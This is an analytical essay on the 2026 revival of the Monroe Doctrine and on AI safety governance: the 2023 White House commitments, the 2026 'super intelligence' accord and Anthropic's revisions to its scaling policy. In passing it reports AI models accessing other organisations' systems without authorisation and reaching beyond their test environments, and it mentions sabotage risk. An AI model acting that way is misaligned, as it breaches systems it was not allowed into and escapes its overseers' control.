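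The change of administration explains this reversal better than a change in US power. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats Kerry's speech as an admission of declining US capacity, and points to $119 billion in Chinese loans to Latin America since 2005, most of it to left-wing governments. But China had not retreated by 2018, when Tillerson cited its growing influence as a reason for concern. China's growing influence could support either dropping the doctrine or reviving it, depending on who was in office.

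Trump's first administration changed US rhetoric more than US actions. In 2017 Trump spoke of a possible "military option" in Venezuela, but he relied on sanctions and on recognising an opposition leader as president.

### The Trump Corollary

In his second term Trump made the revival official. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) promises to "reassert and enforce the Monroe Doctrine" and to restore "American preeminence in the Western Hemisphere". The strategy calls this a "Trump Corollary". Under it, the United States will bar competitors from outside the hemisphere from placing forces there or owning or controlling "strategically vital assets".

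The part about forces is close to what Kennedy said in 1962. The part about ownership owes more to the Lodge resolution of 1912, which covered only places of military value. The strategy also covers ports, key infrastructure and other assets "broadly defined".

Other aims in the strategy have little to do with keeping rival powers out. It calls for governments stable enough to discourage migration to the United States, and for help against drug cartels, with lethal force where necessary. Countries that depend most on the United States should give its companies "sole-source contracts", awarded without competing bids. Monroe mentioned none of these aims. Theodore Roosevelt did want orderly neighbours, but his stated aim was still to keep Europe out.

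The strategy also professes a "Predisposition to Non-Interventionism", which it traces to the Declaration of Independence. It says rigid adherence is impossible for a country with so many interests, and sets only "a high bar" for intervention. This is much weaker than the absolute ban of 1936. The chapter on the western hemisphere does not mention the OAS or the Rio Treaty, whereas Johnson had felt the need to cite the OAS even while sidestepping it.

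Analysts disagreed about how seriously to take the document. Chatham House's *The 'Trump Corollary' in the US security strategy brings a new focus* (2025) read it as a demand for political, economic, commercial and military control of the hemisphere, but described the plan as disordered. Berg and McKinley (2025), in *Experts React*, described it as more a statement of ambitions than a blueprint. Most national security strategies can reasonably be read that way, but the administration acted on this one within a month.

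### Venezuela, January 2026

Before dawn on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. The raid killed dozens of Venezuelan soldiers, 32 Cuban security personnel and at least two civilians.

Trump justified the operation by saying that Maduro was under indictment in the United States, that Venezuela had been hosting foreign adversaries, and that US companies would revive its oil industry. He placed the operation in a tradition going back to Monroe but said that the United States had "superseded" the old doctrine "by a lot". He added that people now called it the "Donroe Doctrine", a name the New York Post had put on its front page a year earlier. Most presidents who widened the doctrine had presented the new claim as what Monroe meant all along,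 or as something that followed from it, whereas Trump cited Monroe for authority and boasted of having gone further.

Two days later, the Atlantic Council's *The Trump Corollary is officially in effect* (2026) described the raid as an application of the corollary and a chance to redesign the hemisphere's defence.

The legal objections were serious. The UN Charter bans force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the United States was not responding to an armed attack and had no such authorisation. Congress had not approved the operation either. The administration described it as law enforcement with military support, and did not regard Maduro as a legitimate president after the disputed election of 2024. Many other governments did not recognise him either, which weakens his claim to a head of state's immunity from prosecution but does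 not make an attack on his country lawful.

The administration did prepare a legal opinion, but *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, questions whether such opinions still matter. It argues that this was not an isolated use of force. The government had deposed a head of state, proposed to control Venezuela and its oil, possibly for years, and tied all this to a strategy that leaves military action to the president's discretion.

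The Justice Department's 1962 opinion required the United States to try collective bodies first if time allowed. Trump had spent months building up forces in the Caribbean, so there was time, but he did not ask the OAS for authority. Maduro's government had announced its withdrawal from the OAS in 2017, which complicates any argument from the OAS Charter, but the UN Charter bound both countries regardless.

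Latin American governments disagreed about the operation. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay joined Spain in a statement rejecting it. President Javier Milei of Argentina celebrated it, although his country had once led the campaign for a ban on intervention. This disagreement made the ban much harder to defend.

### The rest of 2026

Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and kept most of his government in place. The United States eased its oil sanctions and gained considerable influence over Venezuela's finances and foreign policy. This influence resembles Roosevelt's control of the Dominican customs houses more than anything Monroe proposed. Talks between the government and the opposition began in August, but by early December Venezuela had not held a new presidential election.

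Trump extended the policy to other countries. In March US forces began operations against drug gangs in Ecuador, with the support of its president, and Trump launched a regional security grouping called the Shield of the Americas. His demands for Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark, ended in an agreement that the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed on 22 September. It enlarged the US role in the island's defence but affirmed Danish sovereignty.

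In July the Pentagon's head of policy defended the approach in *Elbridge Colby on the Opportunities of the "Donroe Doctrine"* (2026), describing a "fundamental change" in the region. *The Donroe Doctrine Is Here to Stay After the Midterms* (Oner, 2026) argues that the policy will outlast November's congressional elections. It may well last while Trump is president, but the history since 2013 gives little reason to expect it to bind his successors. Officials revived the doctrine easily because Monroe's words were still famous and no treaty had repealed them or fixed their meaning. A later president could disown the Trump Corollary just as easily, and another could then bring it back. The Greenland agreement would be harder to reinterpret, because Denmark and Greenland also signed it and can object to a new reading.

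## The White House AI commitments of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 President Joe Biden's White House announced voluntary AI safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, said these included most of the organisations able to build frontier models. Eighteen months later Donald Trump returned to the presidency and, on his first day, revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. He could not revoke the companies' commitments, but the administration that had asked for them was no longer in office.

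The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

1. Have internal and outside experts attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming"), including risks from weapons, cyberattacks and bias.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and dishonest insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
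5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are much more exact than others. Under the third, only staff whose jobs require it may handle the model weights. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, which almost any company could claim to be doing. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the promise about AI-generated content apparently didn't cover text. None of the eight obliged a company to hold back a dangerous model, though the Seoul commitments did a year later.

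The companies said they intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, so both sides expected law to replace the commitments. But the clause does not specify whose regulations would count, or what happens if none arrive. The verb "intend" also makes it easy for a company to drop the commitments by changing its mind.

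### The change of scope in September 2023

Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". The eight headings stayed the same, but the definition of the models they covered changed.

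In July 2023, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Suppose the best model in the industry scores 90 on a test and a smaller company's best scores 60. If that company builds a model that scores 75, the September definition covers it but the July definition does not. Without the change, most of the new signatories could have promised to test and report on their models without having any that the promise covered. For the leading companies, the September definition covers at least as much as the July one, since a model that beats everyone's best must also beat its maker's best.

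This assumes that "current" means current when the company releases the model. If it means current in July 2023, the July definition covers more models every year, and by now would include many small, cheap ones that are better than GPT-4 was. A company can therefore choose a narrow or a broad reading without changing the text. Under the usual reading, both definitions leave out a model slightly weaker than its maker's best, even if hundreds of millions of people use it.

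The September amendment covered more models but weakened some duties for each one. Companies would give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would carry out red-teaming consistent with their contractual obligations. The first qualification is sensible, because a music generator does not need a test for chemical weapons. The second is more worrying, because companies write their own contracts.

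### Did companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on phrases in the text. Model weight security, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

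Two researchers scored every company on every indicator independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. That is only moderate agreement, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The team blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments, which would also make it hard for the public to tell when a company had broken one.

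The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Their other results also suggest that the type of company mattered more than when it signed. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average.

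Weight security had the lowest average score, below the 34.4% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but the paper gives two sets of figures for it. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, while the results table gives 23%, with ten at zero. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the table but is on the introduction's list of companies at zero. Some of the low scorers mostly do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect.

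The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, is also partly misleading. Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight companies that make them averaged 83.9%, which is still good.

A score of zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, but the company might be keeping its promise without publishing anything about it. Only the sixth commitment required public reports, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves in detail. A company might also earn a point without keeping its promise, because the scores rest on companies' own descriptions and the researchers could not inspect their internal practices. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. For example, every signatory earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities,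 but companies like to advertise those anyway.

The evidence ends three weeks before Biden left office, so the scores do not show how companies behaved under Trump. They would make a good baseline if someone applied the same 30 indicators again.

### After the change of government

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments. The announcements remain on an archived copy of Biden's White House site, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

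The promises mostly dropped out of use. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports the removal and that Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company still intended to honour the commitments.

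Anthropic also keeps a page that matches its practices to its voluntary commitments, to explain how it is "meeting and working towards" them (Anthropic, 2024). Wang and colleagues praised the page for showing how the White House commitments overlapped with others. The July 2026 version still describes red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws, and published reports on Anthropic's models, but its entries on those subjects cite the G7 countries' code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and two other initiatives, not the promises to the White House (Anthropic, 2026). Dropping the citation while keeping much of the practice matters less than stopping the tests would, but it makes a later retreat easier because fewer people will remember which promise the company is retreating from.

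The commitments should still apply under the terms of the 2023 text. Congress has passed no general law covering the same issues, though some state and European laws now cover parts of them. A company could argue that those laws have triggered the expiry clause, but it would have to do so separately for each commitment.

### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

The Trump administration moved back towards safety testing in 2026. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced new agreements to evaluate companies' models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the change to models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves.

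Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the order on 2 June.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model qualified, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose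 together. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

The order gave companies a concrete way to share information with the government. Wang and colleagues had found that only OpenAI and Anthropic were doing so. The order is much narrower than the 2023 commitments, which it does not mention, because a model qualifies only through its cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from making AI systems safe to making them secure, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days proves too short.

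It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows the government might do this has a stronger reason to volunteer for a review, so the framework may be less voluntary than its terms suggest.

The framework was due by 1 August. Early that month, the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but did not publish the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resulting complaints.

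On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might need to keep some parts secret, but wanted the standards, structure and operating details made public. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could let the leading companies shape regulation in their own favour. They also thought Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own laws.

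The government has good reason to keep its tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on a test it had seen, but that does not justify hiding the procedure. Zhu could trace how companies weakened their safety frameworks because the companies had published the old and new versions. Nobody outside the government and the participating companies can trace changes to rules they have never seen.

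### The accord of 29 September 2026

Nearly four months after the order, Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use the term.

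Several signatories had recently had embarrassing incidents. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments.

The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. It sets out four layers of controls and audits:

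1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
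4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could be quite useful. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff makes it harder for executives to ignore such warnings, if its members are independent and know enough to ask good questions.

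By Mascellino's account, companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish the four layers. The word can express either a duty or a recommendation, but the signatories also committed themselves to the measures whether or not laws followed, which favours reading it as a duty. Within a day of the signing, the Free Press Journal reported that the document "mandates" the layers and that companies "must" carry them out, which is stronger than the wording supports. A future executive who finds the audits inconvenient could just as easily adopt a weaker interpretation.

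Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but he did not set a penalty for breaking it. The 2023 commitments had no penalties either. Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing the accord. Trump also said that it was "very hard" for somebody from outside to "get into these models" because they were so complex, although the accord's third layer depends on outside auditors.

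The people involved already disagreed about how much they had agreed to. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei's view with that of Trump's adviser David Sacks, who considered the work finished. Trump compared the accord to a constitution. The accord allows that laws might eventually make sense, but in 2023 the White House had presented new laws as necessary. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

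### Comparing the two sets of promises

| 2023 commitment | Closest part of the 2026 accord | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by internal and outside experts | Monitoring of models, with internal and outside checks | Kept in a different form; adds alignment and unauthorised hacking; does not name bias or self-replication |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | Regular meetings between companies on standards and best practices | Narrower |
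| Protecting model weights | None of the four layers | Dropped |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | None of the four layers | Dropped |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | None of the four layers | Dropped |
| Public reports on models | Reports to a board committee | Replaced by internal reporting |
| Research on societal risks | None of the four layers | Dropped |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | None of the four layers | Dropped |
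| No equivalent | A team to check the controls, outside audits of them, and board oversight | Added |

The 2026 accord covers a narrower subject than the 2023 commitments, but its method is stronger. In 2023 the companies promised to carry out certain activities but created no way to check that they had, which Wang and colleagues considered the main flaw in the design. The 2026 signatories partly corrected this by promising to have outsiders check their controls. But Wang and colleagues had recommended that the public be able to verify commitments, and an auditor who reports to the board does not give the public that ability. Companies also presumably choose and pay their own auditors, which may make some auditors reluctant to criticise them.

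Weight security is the most surprising omission. It was the worst area in 2024, and a thief could do more damage with a more powerful model. Controls on a company's own models do little good if someone steals the weights and runs them elsewhere.

Only five of the sixteen earlier signatories signed again, joined by xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in July 2023, did not. The accord's reported terms don't cancel the older promises, and because it created no regulatory requirements, it seems unlikely to trigger their expiry clause. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia are now bound on paper by both sets, and the other eleven by the first, though people will probably judge companies by the newer, shorter list.

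The change of president helps explain why the 2023 commitments fell out of use, but it explains the accord less well. Trump was president both when the government stopped mentioning Biden's approach and when it asked for new promises. The main change in between was that AI models had become able to break into computer systems. Theodore Roosevelt had similarly changed his mind after the blockade of Venezuela. But Roosevelt gained authority by citing Monroe, a revered president long dead, whereas Trump had little to gain from citing Biden, a recent opponent, and was better served by a new promise he could call his own.

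### Signs of implementation

The White House followed up within a week, when Trump announced on 4 October a group led by the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This suggests that senior officials are still interested in the subject, but it is not evidence that any company has set up the four layers.

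Better evidence would be the names of auditors and board members, the scope of each audit, and examples of problems that companies fixed because of an audit. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the accord was responsible. Two months before signing, Anthropic listed outside organisations that had tested its models, and said that it shared its risk reports with its board and submitted them to external review. Testing a model is different from auditing whether a company's controls work, so the accord may still require something new of Anthropic. But a company that already does most of what it promises can keep the promise without changing much. A real test will come only when an auditor's findings would delay a profitable release.

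## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew most of that promise. Nine months later it delayed training a model, although apparently no rule required it to.

Anthropic kept the same chief executive throughout, so a new one cannot explain these changes, but the market did change. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it was a small challenger to OpenAI and language models were "essentially chat interfaces", as Anthropic (2026) recalled in announcing the third version. By November 2026 it had raised $81 billion in an initial public offering, the largest on record according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

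### The first promise and its exception

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Version 1.0 sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, and required better protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models before it could follow the rules for their level. A pause commitment is a promise like this one, to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are ready.

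Version 1.0 made an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help prevent it. The company would consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have met this description.

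Anthropic wanted the threat of a pause to push staff to finish a model's safeguards in time for its launch. There is some evidence that it did. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic announced no pause in training under the policy's early versions, but it would not have needed one if the policy made it prepare in time.

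Anthropic suspected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time models needed them. But it did not make that help a condition of the promise. It left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined for the time being. On paper, if models needed the safeguards and governments were not helping, Anthropic would have to pause for as long as it took to put them in place.

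### Three revisions, 2024–2025

Version 2.0 (October 2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote replaced the emergency exception with a broader competitor clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without comparable safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world.

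Suppose an American rival released a poorly protected model that could help people make biological weapons. Version 1.0 gave Anthropic no grounds to do the same. Version 2.0 allowed it, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own model would add little to the existing danger. In return, Anthropic would have to acknowledge how large the overall danger was and press the US government to regulate every company. By adding this clause a year after making the promise, Anthropic changed what the promise meant. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the "most notable changes" in version 2.0 at some length but does not mention the clause.

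According to the changelog, Anthropic replaced several exact requirements with general ones. For instance, version 1.0 required a testing buffer so that the company would notice dangerous abilities well before a model six times larger acquired them. Version 2.0 dropped the number because the science of testing could not support it. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six.

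At the same time, Anthropic admitted to some breaches. Its running log of updates records that it finished one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one area around the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). None of this sounds dangerous, and few companies would have disclosed it. Still, in two of these cases Anthropic responded by relaxing the rule it had broken. It explained that rushed tests are worse tests, which is reasonable, but a company could give the same kind of explanation for relaxing rules that matter more.

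Version 2.1, of March 2025, split the threshold for AI research into two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. That commitment had guarded against vagueness by stopping Anthropic from building a model first and deciding afterwards what counted as too dangerous.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning exceptionally skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

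Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The point about likelihood is fair, but a single employee who leaked the weights online would give everybody an unguarded model. Anthropic also narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or making the standard easier.

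### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals in one column, and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. Most of the demanding safeguards are in the industry column, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Effect |
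|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without the required safeguards, subject to the competitor clause | Delay promised only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures | Weaker |
| Theft by states | ASL-4 security, not yet defined in detail, at the higher threshold for AI research | Strong protection only as a recommendation to the industry; Anthropic promises ambitious security research | Weaker |
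| AI research threshold | Two thresholds: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up the scaling of AI | One threshold: automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams | Harder to reach |
| External review | Advice from outside experts on the company's assessments | Published review by independent experts, compulsory if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions | Stronger, in limited cases |
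| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public overviews | Public Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals | Stronger |

The remaining pause commitment is in an appendix. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if every competitor that has or nearly has such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot.

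If Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its rivals do not all have strong safety measures. This is probably the most likely situation in a competitive market, and one where keeping a promise to pause would require a sacrifice from Anthropic. Another commitment in the appendix might apply. Anthropic says it will make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if doing so is no more expensive for it, but adds that it would not necessarily delay anything for this.

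On security, the industry column refers to a scale from SL1 to SL5 by RAND, a US research institute. SL4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Version 3.0 recommends roughly that level of security for models that could help design new biological weapons or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic itself promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, to record and analyse everything important that happens in its AI development, and to complete "moonshot" projects aimed at much better security. By 2 April it had launched the projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Starting a research project is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, so this early success is little evidence that the weights are safer.

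Under the old policy, a model crossed the AI research threshold if it could do an entry-level researcher's work, and Anthropic then had to show how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 the company stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold. It had already chosen to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models without waiting for them to cross it, and version 3.0 makes that subject a standard part of the Risk Reports. However, a model reaching that level of ability no longer triggers any requirement.

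The new reporting rules are an improvement. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and describe any safety goals it missed. If the company proceeds largely because rivals would create the danger anyway, the report must be approved by the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors and has no financial stake in the company. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". J. Reuben Clark claimed the equivalent power for the United States in 1928, but without a commitment like Anthropic's to publish its reasons twice a year.

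Version 3.0 also fits poorly with Anthropic's Seoul promise. Anthropic said it would hold back a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds, and it made no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could correctly reply that it sets those thresholds itself and that the Seoul text lets it change its approach, but then the promise would do little to constrain it.

### Anthropic's argument

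Anthropic based the rewrite on what economists call a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone cannot achieve a result that all of them want. The argument has four steps:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all AI developers do.
2. The old policy committed Anthropic to a fixed standard of safety whatever the others did.
3. If Anthropic paused and the others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
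4. A pause by Anthropic alone could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its argument, like Theodore Roosevelt's for running Dominican customs houses, depends on a prediction about what rivals would do if it held back.

Anthropic had other reasons. It had expected that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for any one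 company to achieve alone. RAND had described SL5, the highest security level, as "currently not possible".

The old policy also created a perverse incentive. Anthropic still had to define ASL-4 and ASL-5, and the easiest way to avoid a ruinous pause was to define them so that it could comply. The company acknowledged that it could have done this, but said that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is perhaps its best argument. Whoever makes a strict promise and fills in the details later may choose convenient ones, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than an open retreat.

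### What the critics dispute

Whether pausing alone does more harm than good depends largely on what would happen without Anthropic. Roger Dearnaley gives a simple version of the calculation in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the arrival of very powerful AI has about an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with somebody else in the lead, stopping alone is a bad bet.

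The arithmetic is fine, but any company could make the same argument about itself. If several do, each has a reason to keep racing, and the race probably lowers everyone's chances. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a pause would persuade others to slow down.

Anthropic in particular should take that possibility seriously. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices attract good employees and rivals then copy them. He considers these effects "very strong". If he is right, a pause might also spread. Anthropic could answer that rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice and appeal to recruits, whereas a pause would mean giving up months of progress and would not appeal to recruits. That seems plausible, but it means that the race to the top works best for the least important practices.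 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence in order to lead by example, which encourages others to race, and that its example still falls far short of what is needed.

Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. It has to expect that other companies will also notice when it replaces a strict policy with a looser one, and they could loosen theirs too.

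Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race. He thinks it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law (Atlas Daily, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). This criticism of the industry has some force, but it is only partly fair to Anthropic, because Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal one. But Anthropic's own proposals have not always satisfied its allies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

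Atlas Daily's account also gives some evidence against the idea that the market punishes restraint. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after Anthropic refused to relax its limits on military use for the Pentagon. But customers may reward a dramatic refusal more readily than a delayed product, so this doesn't show that they would have rewarded a pause.

The damage to trust is harder to measure. People joined Anthropic, defended it or argued for its approach partly because it had said it would pause. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company worth $1 trillion that is losing allies who helped build it. Many things besides the policy contributed to that, including the money.

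The policy had always been open to amendment, had included the competitor clause since 2024, and had never defined the safeguards for the most dangerous models, so Anthropic's defenders can say that careful readers should not have been surprised. But these facts also mean that the promise had sounded firmer than it was for at least sixteen months, and Anthropic had benefited from that. Version 3.0 describes more accurately what the company will do. Whether that makes up for the loss of the old promise depends on how likely one thinks Anthropic was to keep it once doing so became expensive. If that was unlikely, little was lost, though even a doubtful promise gives employees something to cite when they argue with their managers.

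### Versions 3.1 to 3.3

Anthropic revised the new policy three times in its first three months. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, contained two edits that the company called clarifications.

One edit concerned the threshold for AI research. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. The difference could be large if AI tools let researchers do twice as much work but a shortage of computing power limits their experiments, because capabilities would then improve at less than twice the speed. Anthropic probably meant this all along, but the edit rules out the reading under which a model would have reached the threshold sooner.

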